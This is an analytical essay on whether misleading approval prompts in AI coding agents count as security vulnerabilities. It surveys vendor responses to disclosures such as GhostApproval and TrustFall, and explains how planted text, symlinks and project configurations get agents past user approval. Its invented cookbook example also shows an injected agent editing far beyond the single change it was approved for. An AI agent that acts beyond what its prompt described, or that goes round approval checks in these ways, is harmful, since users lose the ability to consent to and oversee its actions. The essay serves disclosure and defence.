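# Does a user's approval settle whether an AI agent flaw is a vulnerability?

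## Approval prompts, vulnerability reports and security boundaries

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to edit files, run commands or send messages for its user. A mistaken command can do serious damage, so many agents stop before a risky action and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny that one action. The coding agents Cursor, Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI) do this by default.

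Security researchers have found cases in which the approval prompt misled the user about what the agent was going to do, and vendors disagree about whether such cases are vulnerabilities. Wiz reported the findings in *GhostApproval* to six vendors. Three fixed the behaviour, two acknowledged the report and went silent, and one called it "outside our threat model". A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks its product should withstand. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Cursor, one of the three that shipped a fix, also issued a CVE, a public identifier for an acknowledged vulnerability. Much of this disagreement is about what the user's click is for.

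### From proposal to execution

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to check that yesterday's changes broke nothing. Without being told which tool to use, the model decides to run the project's tests and proposes the command. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Under MCP, tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own.

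The proposal then goes to the program that surrounds the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compares the command with the user's deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents has a longer version of this check, with six steps: custom scripts, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function the developer writes to decide any remaining cases. Several of the earlier steps can approve or refuse the call, in which case nobody sees a prompt.

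The program, not the model, enforces the rules about which proposals need approval. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in a file, page or message, and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions. That text can change what the model proposes, but it doesn't change the approval rules. The approval prompt is therefore often the first place a person sees what the attacker is trying to do.

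Anthropic's innocuous sample prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of this form, approve it and switch to a mode in which a second model reviews actions, or refuse. Once the user approves, the program runs the command, and the effects may be permanent. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that, for agents in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, restoring the files does not undo finished commands, network requests or deployments.

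Even after a user approves a command, a sandbox can limit which files and network addresses it can reach, with the operating system enforcing those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In its usual preset, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Approval there allows an exception to a limit that otherwise applies. In a product that runs approved commands without a sandbox, an approved command can access anything the user's account can.

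### Four places to say yes

"The user approved it" can refer to different approvals. The earliest usually comes when the user opens a project, through a one-time dialog for trusting the folder. Accepting it covers what the project's own files configure. In Visual Studio Code, an untrusted folder opens in a restricted mode with agents switched off. Claude Code lists the project's allow rules in the dialog and doesn't apply them until the user accepts. It applies the project's deny and ask rules either way, since they can only add restrictions. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes a similar dialog that is off by default.

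The user may have to approve a second time when connecting a tool server, the program that offers tools to the agent over MCP. Cursor prompts the user to approve the connection and then each call to one of the server's tools. In Visual Studio Code, a server configured in the project's own files inherits the trust that the user gave the folder, so trusting a folder can also allow a tool server that the user never considered separately.

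The prompt for a single action, already described, often lets the user create a standing rule. A standing rule is a form of auto-approval, which covers any setting or mode that lets an agent act without asking the user at that moment. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a Visual Studio Code user can allow a command once, for the session, or always, and a rule for the opening words of a command covers later commands that start the same way but end differently. Claude Code saves a permanent rule for the whole code repository. It offers "don't ask again" only where the prompt can show everything that the choice would allow, so Anthropic evidently thinks that a permanent approval should not cover more than the user could read.

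A user may give these approvals months apart and with different information each time. Someone who approves a test command has seen the command, but someone who trusts a folder may have seen a list of rules or only a question about the folder. According to Microsoft's guide, trust lets something run but "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe".

### What happens to a report

A researcher who finds a flaw in an agent sends the vendor a report with steps to reproduce it. Cursor takes reports by email, and Anthropic takes reports about Claude Code through HackerOne, a bounty platform that runs reporting programs for vendors. The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the report describes a vulnerability, how severe it is and whether to fix it.

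A report submitted through a platform can be triaged twice, first by the platform's staff and then by the vendor. HackerOne's *Report States* includes a state for reports that HackerOne's staff have validated and that now await the vendor's review, with the outcome still open. Intigriti's staff can close a report as out of scope or informative before it reaches the vendor, according to *Submission states & close reasons*. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a GitLab engineer reviews the platform's validation, checks whether the report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate, and calculates a severity score only for reports that pass these checks.

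A researcher can be entirely right about the facts and still have a report closed as "informative", "informational", "out of scope" or "won't fix", and the label often doesn't show why. At HackerOne, "informative" means that the report contains valid information that requires no action. Vendors use it both for submissions outside the program's scope and for risks they have accepted. It doesn't change the researcher's reputation score, whereas a resolved report adds seven points and a "not applicable" one subtracts five. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* separates the two cases. An "informational" report is valid but rejected, perhaps as an accepted business risk, while an "out of scope" report counts as invalid because the program's brief excludes it. Google's equivalent label is "won't fix", which its *Frequently asked questions* says can mean that the product works as intended, that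 the impact is too small to act on, or that Google had already found the problem.

The label also depends on which vendor closes the report. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, which is a blog post and not a primary record, says three vendors received reports of the same behaviour, in which trust in a folder carries over into every later session. Anthropic marked the report "informative", OpenAI marked it "informational" and Google marked it "won't fix".

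The phrase "intended behaviour" often comes up in disputes over approval. An older Microsoft text, *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, excludes weaknesses that a product has by design, however inadequate the protection. It counts a programming error that makes a 256-bit cipher discard half of its key as a vulnerability, but not a developer's deliberate choice of a 40-bit cipher, even though the 40-bit cipher is far weaker than the 128 bits left by the error. Under this definition, whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends heavily on what the designer intended. A vendor who intends a folder trust dialog to cover everything in the folder can therefore accept everything in a researcher's report about it and still close the report.

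Paying for a report, fixing the flaw and recording it publicly are also separate decisions. In a case that Slashdot relayed from *The Register*, a Google reward panel told a researcher in April 2026 that the software was "working as intended" and paid nothing, but said the product team might fix the issue anyway. Nearly three months later, the case was still listed as accepted and in progress, with no fix or CVE.

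CVE identifiers come from a network of authorized issuers, and vendors often issue them for their own products. A vendor's refusal carries weight, but it can be overruled. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that issuer declines or doesn't act within 72 hours, a body higher up in the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another issuer assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the vendor finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. MITRE, which runs an issuer of last resort, can assign an identifier after a valid dispute, but it handles the request in turn with all the others.

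### Microsoft's two questions

Microsoft publishes the test it applies to vulnerability reports about Windows. When the first version came out in 2018, Warfield, of the company's Security Response Center, said it was meant to tell researchers which kinds of vulnerability Microsoft intends to fix with a security update. The central term is "security boundary", by which Microsoft means a dividing line in software between parts that are trusted to different degrees, keeping each part's code and data apart from the other's. Microsoft's standard example is the boundary between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs. Other boundaries separate one user's files from another's, and a web page from the computer that displays it.

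For each report, Microsoft asks two questions:

1. Does the flaw defeat what a security boundary or a security feature is meant to achieve?
2. Is it severe enough to meet the bar for servicing, that is, for a security update or official guidance?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. If either is no, it will by default consider the problem for the next version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

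A "security feature" in the first question is a protection that Microsoft expects to meet its stated goal in full, such as disk encryption that keeps data unreadable while the device is off. Microsoft separately lists defense-in-depth features, which lower risk but have known limits, and by default it does not issue security updates for bypasses of them. It reasons that a bypass alone is not enough for an attacker, who also needs a flaw in a real boundary or a trick such as social engineering. The defense-in-depth list includes User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for an administrator's consent.

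The outcome therefore depends on which list a protection is on. Microsoft treats a component as a boundary only if the company has named it as one. The CVE rules are broader, since their definition of a vulnerability includes "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A vendor that never promised anything about its approval prompts could answer no to Microsoft's first question and still face an argument that the prompts implied a policy.

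Microsoft wrote its criteria for Windows, and they don't apply to AI agents. Agent vendors use the same vocabulary, but not always for the same thing. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands in Visual Studio Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor has a similar disclaimer for the modes that let commands run unprompted. Both disclaimers are about skipping the prompt, and they don't address what the vendor owes a user who saw a prompt and was misled by it. Snowflake's *Security*, however, describes the approval flows of the company's desktop agent as part of the "trust boundaries the product enforces".

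### Three meanings of "approval is a security boundary"

The phrase can carry at least three claims, and people slide between them.

In one sense, a security boundary is the point past which the user, not the vendor, is responsible for what happens. Anthropic expresses a similar idea on its security page for Claude Code: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic applies this idea to folder trust and considers execution after the user accepts to be the boundary working as intended.

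Another claim is that the prompt is a control the vendor will defend, which is close to what Microsoft means by a security boundary or a full security feature. Under this claim, if the prompt fails, that failure is a vulnerability the vendor has to address.

The weakest claim a vendor can make for an approval prompt is that it lowers risk, without guaranteeing protection. The prompt catches some bad actions and misses others, and the vendor will improve it when it can. Under Microsoft's scheme, such a prompt is a defense-in-depth feature, not a security boundary.

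An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The owner of an online cookbook uses an agent to keep its forty recipes tidy. One recipe, sent in by a reader, contains a sentence that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent prompts the owner to approve changing one title to "Lentil soup". The owner approves, and the agent changes all forty titles. A researcher reproduces this and reports it.

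A triager who thinks that clicking approve makes the owner responsible closes the report as intended behaviour, reasoning that the owner chose to use the agent, let it read the recipe and approved an edit. The triager doesn't consider whether the prompt described that edit correctly.

A triager who treats the prompt as a defended control considers only that. The prompt is there to limit the agent to changes the owner agreed to, and here it failed. The report therefore describes a vulnerability, so the vendor accepts it and the triager moves on to severity. Forty wrong titles are a nuisance but easy to correct, so the fix may well wait for the next release.

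A triager who considers the approval prompt only a risk-reducing feature will probably agree with every factual statement in the report, mark it informative and pass it to the product team as a suggestion. To get further, the researcher would have to show that a security boundary the vendor does defend had also failed.

If the prompt instead listed all forty new titles and the owner approved them in a hurry, all three triagers would close the report. The approval would be informed in the sense that the prompt correctly stated what the agent would do, whether or not the owner read to the end.

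## The case that an approved action is not a vulnerability

People who would close the cookbook report as intended behaviour, as the triager did, have real arguments for doing so. The first is about whose authority an agent uses.

A security flaw normally lets someone do what they could not do before. A program that breaks into the Windows kernel, for example, gains powers it did not have. An agent that runs an approved command gains no such powers, because the user could have typed the same command. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that an approved command can write outside the project folder, so a researcher who reports such a write is describing documented behavior.

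Developers were also running other people's code long before agents arrived. Installing a package or building a downloaded project can run whatever code its author put there. In *Before the first prompt* (2026), Datadog Security Labs showed other ways a trusted project can run code in Codex and Claude Code, and advised developers to treat trusting a project "like running its setup script". If a setup script deletes someone's files, people blame the script's author, and perhaps the person who ran it, but not the shell that executed it.

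Users also have to be able to authorize dangerous actions. Sometimes a user wants to delete a folder or replace a database, and the command can look the same when an attacker is behind it. If a vendor counted every harmful approved action as a flaw in its product, it could fix the flaw only by refusing the action to everyone. Settings that are copied along with a project raise the same problem. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported three vulnerabilities that the security company Check Point had found in how Claude Code handled such settings. They still accept the reason for including settings in a project, which is that a developer who copies it gets the same tools as the rest of the team without setting them up by hand.

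### The comparison with malware

Vendors also have a practical worry about volume. If every successful prompt injection counted as a vulnerability, the triage queue would never empty.

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2025) makes this argument by comparing prompt injection with malware. When a vendor blocks one injected text, researchers find another that works, often on the same day, so announcing a "fix" gives users a false sense of safety. Similarly, a computer that can run any program can run harmful ones. Researchers don't privately report each new piece of malware to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. They publish it quickly so that others can recognize it, and nobody considers the problem fixed once the malware's fingerprint is on a blocklist. Bargury wants researchers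 to handle successful injections the same way. He writes, "Anything your agent can do for you, an attacker can do too", and attributes this exposure to a design choice that accepts risk in exchange for power.

This is a good reason not to open a vulnerability case for each new sentence that fools a model. But the essay does not defend closing reports quietly. Bargury objects to private reporting because it hides from users a risk that vendors chose on their behalf. Bargury makes an exception for risky choices that vendors make without realizing it, which researchers should still report, provided the report concerns "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt".

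What a product's approval prompt shows, and what approval then enables, are surely part of the product's architecture. A new text that gets the model to propose a bad command is like a new piece of malware. But an approval prompt that misdescribes the command, which is the complaint in GhostApproval, is a fault in the product, and it is just as fixable however much deceptive content exists elsewhere.

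### Before or after the dialog

The clearest test of this position came in spring 2026, when Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a report from the security company Adversa AI, showed that a project could start programs chosen by its author on a developer's machine as soon as the developer accepted the folder trust dialog. The programs started as tool servers, before the model had done anything. This involved no prompt injection, so the malware comparison doesn't help, and the case for the position has to rest on the developer's consent.

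Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. Its reasoning is known mainly through Utevsky, who disagrees with it, and Anthropic did not respond when Help Net Security asked for comment. According to Utevsky, Anthropic considers the folder trust dialog the security boundary for everything a project configures, so a user who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including any tool servers.

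Anthropic had accepted a very similar report the previous autumn. That flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu date Check Point's report to 3 September 2025 and Anthropic's fix to 22 September. The fix made tool servers wait for the user's approval. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10.

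Together, the two decisions amount to a rule. Anthropic fixes flaws that let code run before the user accepts the dialog, because that code has crossed the boundary, but it treats the boundary as having worked as intended if the code runs afterwards.

The rule is coherent and easy to apply. A triager only has to establish whether the user approved before the code ran, and doesn't have to guess what the user understood. The rule also treats all project content alike, which matters because many kinds of content can run code. Datadog Security Labs lists hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary programs, among others, and adds that a list of forbidden environment settings will always be incomplete. To police everything that runs after the user trusts a folder, a vendor would have to find every such route. It can more realistically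 promise that nothing from the project runs until the user agrees.

Anthropic has also applied the rule against itself several times, so it did not invent the rule to justify its TrustFall decision. It fixed three more flaws that let a malicious project bypass the trust dialog (GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099*, 2025; OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7*, 2026; NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*). It also fixed a flaw, again reported by Check Point, that could expose a user's access key before the user had answered the dialog.

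The rule does need a dialog, however, and in unattended runs there isn't one.

### What the dialog left out

Utevsky objects that users could not tell what they were agreeing to when they crossed Anthropic's boundary, but doesn't dispute where Anthropic drew it.

In the version that Utevsky tested, the dialog displayed the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". But the programs a project started could read any file the user could, including stored credentials and the source code of other projects, which is far more access than "here" suggests.

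Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that the project's tool server settings could run code, and offered a third choice, to trust the folder but leave the tool servers off. Anthropic removed the warning and the third choice. The new dialog also had "Yes, I trust this folder" already selected, so a developer could accept it by pressing Enter once.

After Anthropic's reply, Adversa tried the same thing on three other command-line agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All three started the project's tool servers once the user accepted the folder trust dialog. The dialogs themselves differed, as Utevsky found:

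| Product | Warns about the project's tool servers? | Lists each server? | Answer already selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Google's dialog shows that a vendor can name the servers before they start. A Gemini user who presses Enter without reading is still as exposed as a Claude Code user, but the list lets the vendor fairly infer more from the keypress. Utevsky concluded that the problem was a convention shared across products, which nobody can disclose to a single vendor, and reported no ruling on TrustFall from the other three companies.

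Utevsky says that whether users make an informed decision under the newer dialog is "not a close question", based on the dialog's wording rather than a study of how developers read it. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* likens the dialog to a browser security warning that almost everyone clicks past. If that is right, fuller wording would have helped only a minority. Still, Anthropic once thought the information worth showing, and a user who never saw it can hardly have consented to the same thing as a user who did.

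Utevsky also found that Claude Code treated two risky kinds of project setting differently. If a project tried to switch off approval prompts, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" already selected. It showed no second warning if a project started its own tool servers, although those servers could do harm without any action by the model. According to Utevsky, Anthropic answered that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the extra warning was defense in depth on one and did not imply a missing boundary on the other. That answer is fair as far as it goes, because a vendor can add a protection in one place without undertaking to add it everywhere.

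Claude Code's behaviour doesn't fully fit the idea that accepting the dialog is consent to a project's whole configuration. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code ignores certain settings when they come from a project's files. One of them controls the menu of models, and Anthropic says it is ignored so that a cloned repository can't relabel the menu. This protects a developer who trusts a folder from misleading menu labels, but Datadog Security Labs could still get a trusted project to run code in August 2026.

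An older decision by Anthropic is the hardest fact to reconcile with the before-or-after rule. In July 2025, Check Point reported that a project's commands could run without further confirmation after the user clicked "Yes, proceed". Under the rule, this needed no fix because the user had already accepted the dialog. Anthropic still made the warning clearer and published a security advisory. In the advisory, which also appears in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic concedes that the dialog "did not properly document" that accepting it would let Claude Code execute files "without additional confirmation". Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) lists the advisory with a severity of 8.7, the same as CVE-2025-59536.

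In 2025, Anthropic treated an unclear dialog as a serious vulnerability in its own right. One could try to reconcile this with the TrustFall decision by arguing that a false assurance is worse than an incomplete description. The 2025 dialog referred to executing files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu understandably expected another prompt before anything ran. The 2026 dialog contained no such assurance, and it did include the word "execute".

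But according to the advisory, the old dialog was flawed because it didn't mention that no further confirmation would follow, and the 2026 wording that Utevsky quotes doesn't mention it either. The before-or-after rule explains most of Anthropic's decisions but can't explain this one, which a researcher reporting a misleading dialog could reasonably cite as precedent.

Anthropic has changed the product since then. As of November 2026, its security page describes a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, though some sessions skip it. Anthropic doesn't say there whether a project's own settings can still answer that prompt in advance, which was the main issue in the TrustFall report. According to the October and November release notes, two more operations now wait until the user has trusted the folder. The screen where users can approve recently blocked actions also now refuses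 an approval if the user can't read the whole action, even if only because the terminal window is too short. Anthropic doesn't connect any of these changes with TrustFall, but the last one suggests that it sees little value in approval of something the user could not have read.

### Cursor and shared responsibility

Cursor took the argument from consent further than Anthropic had, applying it to a case where nobody had approved anything. On 14 July 2026, the security company Mindgard disclosed in *Cursor 0day* that Cursor on Windows could run a malicious program from a project as soon as a developer opened the folder, with no prompt or warning.

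Mindgard had first reported the flaw seven months earlier. When it resubmitted the report through HackerOne in January 2026, the report was closed the next day as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day. From February on, Mindgard repeatedly asked for updates but learned nothing about a fix.

After the flaw became public, Cursor gave two different answers. A spokesperson first told Dark Reading that "we are addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Cursor then told reporters that it operates under a "shared responsibility model", as quoted in The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. The phrase is common in cloud computing, where the provider secures some parts of a system and the customer secures the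 rest.

In its forum post *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor argued that customers decide which repositories, prompts and tools to bring into their environment, and that it gives them controls for managing that trust. It said reports that depend on malicious content already being in that environment "generally fall outside the scope" of its bounty program. Cursor added that the flaw affected only Windows, and only projects containing a program with one exact name. It said customers who work with potentially malicious projects could turn on the folder trust dialog. It also admitted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

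Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that customers can share responsibility only if they can see the decisions they are responsible for. Developers often open unfamiliar projects to inspect them, and opening a folder is not a request to run what's inside. The control that Cursor pointed to was off by default, and its restricted mode also disables the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard named five other developer tools whose makers had fixed variants of the same flaw. It accepted that Cursor may decide which reports earn a bounty, but said that decision is separate from whether customers get a fix.

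Mindgard has the much stronger argument. Under Anthropic's rule the flaw is clearly a vulnerability, because code ran without the user accepting anything. Cursor treated the user's earlier choice of folder as the deciding step. If choosing what to open made the user responsible, very few attacks on developers would count as product flaws, since hostile content nearly always arrives inside something the user opened. That standard would also exclude other Cursor flaws. CVE-2026-26268, the subject of Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*, also needed a malicious project, yet it was assigned a CVE and a high severity score.

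The Mindgard flaw also received a CVE. VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVEs, published it on 17 July, three days after the disclosure. The record, MITRE's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), lists severity scores of 8.8 on one version of the standard scale and 8.7 on another.

In August, Cursor updated its forum post to say that a malicious program of this kind no longer runs when the user opens the folder. Staff confirmed in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)* that they had changed the product's behaviour, and called a user's criticism of their communication "fair feedback". Cursor has left its statement about shared responsibility in place above the update, even though it has fixed the flaw that the statement was supposed to excuse.

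### When a stranger wrote the content

The bluntest version of the argument is that the user attacked themselves. That is true of a developer who writes a harmful configuration, opens the project and accepts the dialog. A vendor should close a report that requires the user to do all of this, because no attacker is involved.

In TrustFall, the project's author is a stranger who wrote the configuration and benefits from it. This also exposes a gap in the argument that nobody gains any privilege. The agent gains no power that the developer lacked, but the author could do nothing on the developer's machine before the keypress. Afterwards, the author's program could do whatever the developer's account allowed.

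Defenders can give up the slogan and keep most of their position. Someone who runs a program from a stranger's email is the stranger's victim, but the email software may still have worked properly. Datadog Security Labs recounts a campaign that Microsoft had described, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. A developer who believes the project is part of a job interview might accept even a complete and accurate trust dialog, because no wording in it would correct the deception about the recruiter.

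The argument works less well when the content changes after the user approves it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* gives the example of someone who opens an open-source project they maintain in Claude Code. To use the tool, they must confirm in a dialog that they created the project or trust it. It is their own work, so they accept. Months later, strangers are sending in contributions for review. The maintainer's answer was truthful and the files were harmless at the time, but the same approval now covers files that other people wrote. According to Antunovic, three vendors closed reports about this kind of carried-over trust.

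If accepting the dialog is consent to the whole project configuration, then in this case it must also be consent to any later changes to that configuration. Vendors have rejected that reading for narrower approvals. In 2025 Cursor fixed a flaw in which a user's approval of a tool server remained valid after someone had changed what the server would run. According to Tenable, Cursor had tied the approval to the server's name, not its contents. OpenAI has done something similar with hooks in Codex. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition, even in a project the user already trusts. The check doesn't cover other files the hook calls, so a stranger could still change one of those without triggering another review.

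## The case that approval counts only if the prompt was accurate

OpenAI's rule for hooks ties an approval to the exact definition the user reviewed. People who want vendors to treat misleading prompts as vulnerabilities apply the same idea to every approval. In their view, a user consents only to what the prompt described. If the prompt names one file and the agent writes to another, nobody has approved the change to the second file.

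In the cookbook example, the owner approved one new title. The other thirty-nine changes were as unapproved as if the agent had never asked. Wiz describes this kind of consent as "formally present but substantively empty".

The argument resembles Anthropic's before-or-after rule, under which code that runs before the user accepts the trust dialog is a vulnerability because the user hasn't agreed to it. If consent covers only what the prompt described, the user hasn't agreed to a misdescribed action either, even if they clicked to approve it. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the rule has to say that the user agreed earlier, by trusting the folder.

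The argument applies whether or not users read prompts carefully, because it concerns what a vendor can infer from the click. If the prompt showed the real target, the vendor can fairly hold a user responsible for approving it, even one who was careless. Careful reading wouldn't have helped a user who was shown the wrong target, so the vendor can't hold that user responsible.

It is harder to say how much a prompt has to include. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) sets two conditions for informed consent: the user must know what the action will really do, and enough about the situation to judge the risk. The second condition requires much more than the first, because whether a change is safe can depend on the rest of the project, the user's other software and who wrote the request. No prompt could cover all of that. The argument is easier to defend if it requires only that the prompt correctly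 state the agent's action and its target.

### A standard category for misleading interfaces

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, already includes this kind of fault. *CWE-451* covers interfaces that fail to "properly represent critical information to the user", so that the information or its source can be hidden or faked.

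The category includes long filenames cut off before their dangerous endings, letters from another alphabet that look like familiar ones, windows laid over the part of the screen the user means to click, and false indicators such as a padlock icon on an insecure page. In one of MITRE's examples, which closely resembles the agent cases, an application removed certain formatting codes from a filename before showing it in a permission dialog, so the user saw the wrong name and could grant access to the wrong file.

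Most of MITRE's examples come from web browsers and chat programs. GCVE's *CWE-451*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counts 508 records that cite the category. Exploit Intel's *CWE-451* lists recent ones for Chrome, Safari and Edge, including three Chrome flaws rated medium severity (5.4). Browser makers fix these flaws even though a fake address usually harms only users who believe it and act on it, so they evidently don't think the user's action makes a misleading screen the user's responsibility.

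The category makes it hard to dismiss a misleading prompt as a mere usability complaint, but it has limits as evidence. MITRE tells people to use it only after checking whether a narrower category fits better, and notes that misleading interfaces often result from another weakness. A catalogue of mistakes also doesn't determine which protections a particular vendor has committed to defend.

MITRE has a separate but related category for products that take a potentially unsafe action without involving the user. People easily confuse the two faults, as they did in the public discussion of GhostApproval.

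### Six vendors judge one pattern

GhostApproval is the best available comparison because six vendors received reports of much the same problem within a month. Wiz found that a malicious project could include a link that looked like an ordinary project file but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, and that agents would follow the link and write to the sensitive file. These links, called symbolic links or symlinks, are a normal operating system feature that attackers have misused for decades.

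Wiz published its findings on 8 July 2026. The dates below are all from that year:

| Vendor and product | Reported | Response | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Accepted | 27 May | CVE-2026-12958, 23 June |
| Google, Antigravity | 26 February | Accepted | 22 May | Under assessment in July |
| Cursor | 27 February | Accepted | Version 3.0, 2 April | CVE-2026-50549, 5 June |
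| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged 24 February, then silence | None by 8 July | None |
| Cognition, Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged 23 June, then silence | None by 8 July | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 14 February | Rejected 15 February | Anthropic dates a warning to 5 February | None |

Cursor released version 3.0 on 2 April, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). Wiz dates the fix to 5 June, but that is when the CVE was ready.

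Anthropic replied within a day that the report "falls outside our current threat model" and closed it as informative. Its reasons were that the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session began, and had then approved a permission prompt inside that folder. Wiz calls this position coherent and says it has no definitive answer on who should guard against a deceptive project.

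On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic sent Wiz a further statement. The company said it had shipped a symlink warning in the dialog for file edits on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, as part of hardening after an internal review. It also said that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its triage system.

The statement is hard to reconcile with Wiz's test. Anthropic dates the warning to version 2.1.32, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and the prompt Wiz reproduces shows only the harmless name. Perhaps the February warning covered some edits through links but not the one Wiz tried. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 on work out where links lead and warn the user before writing to sensitive files.

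### Misdescribing an action and acting before asking

Wiz also says that "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six did, and the six products didn't all have the same fault.

Amazon Q changed the file and then offered an Undo button. Windsurf wrote to the disk before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared. Augment read and wrote through links without showing any dialog. In all three products, the user had approved nothing when the damage happened, so AWS could fix its product without deciding whether a misled user has consented.

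Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity did ask for approval first, but Wiz found that each showed the link's harmless name instead of its real target. These are the only cases that bear on whether approval counts when the prompt is inaccurate. Two of the makers shipped a fix and one rejected the report.

In the most striking case, Claude Code, the model's displayed reasoning identified both the link and its target, but the prompt mentioned only editing the harmless-looking file. The information missing from the prompt was therefore already on the user's machine, in the same session. The program could also have obtained it without the model, by using the operating system to look up where the link led.

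Anthropic does treat acting before asking as a vulnerability. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-39861, describes a sandbox escape in which Claude Code wrote outside the project "without prompting the user for confirmation". Forkast mistakenly reported that Claude Code's part in GhostApproval had received this identifier and a fix in version 2.1.64. Wiz's complaint in GhostApproval was about a prompt that did appear but named the wrong file.

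The credits differ as well. Wiz's own vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-39861*, credits a researcher called philts with the discovery, and Anthropic also thanks philts in the advisory that GCVE carries. Both flaws involve links, which probably explains the error. Anthropic has issued no CVE for the behaviour Wiz reported.

Two other Anthropic decisions, both about rules that deny Claude Code access to particular files, are harder to reconcile with its position. In October 2025, Anthropic accepted a report that Claude Code could reach a forbidden file through a link, a flaw that OSV (2025) rates as low severity. It accepted another report of the same kind in February 2026 (GitLab, *CVE-2026-25724*, 2026).

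If a user says no to a file and a link gets the agent to that file anyway, Anthropic considers it a vulnerability. But if a user says yes to one file and a link takes the agent to a different one, Anthropic considers the user responsible. In both cases, the user made a decision about a named file and the link bypassed that decision.

Anthropic could reply that a deny rule shows what the user specifically wanted to protect, while a user who approves an edit has said nothing about the other file. That difference is real but minor, because a product that asks before changing a file implies that it won't change one without approval. The user shouldn't have to forbid changes to every other file separately.

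Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes a more recent and closer parallel, in which Claude Code on macOS could check one file and then write to another that its sandbox prohibited, with no request to write outside the project. What appears to be the same flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-88968 and fixed in version 2.1.251, according to a post by rulestack (2026) on DEV Community. The program's check was valid only for the file it had examined, and the accuracy argument applies the same standard to a person's check.

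Agents also still act before asking. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) describes a class of flaw that let a project run code at startup in Claude Code and six other agents, before any approval prompt. Manifold Security disclosed it in September. Better-worded prompts would not help with this.

### What Cursor's CVE acknowledges

Cursor is the only vendor that both showed a misleading screen and has a CVE. Its fix supports the accuracy argument less strongly than this suggests, because the same CVE is also assigned to a different finding.

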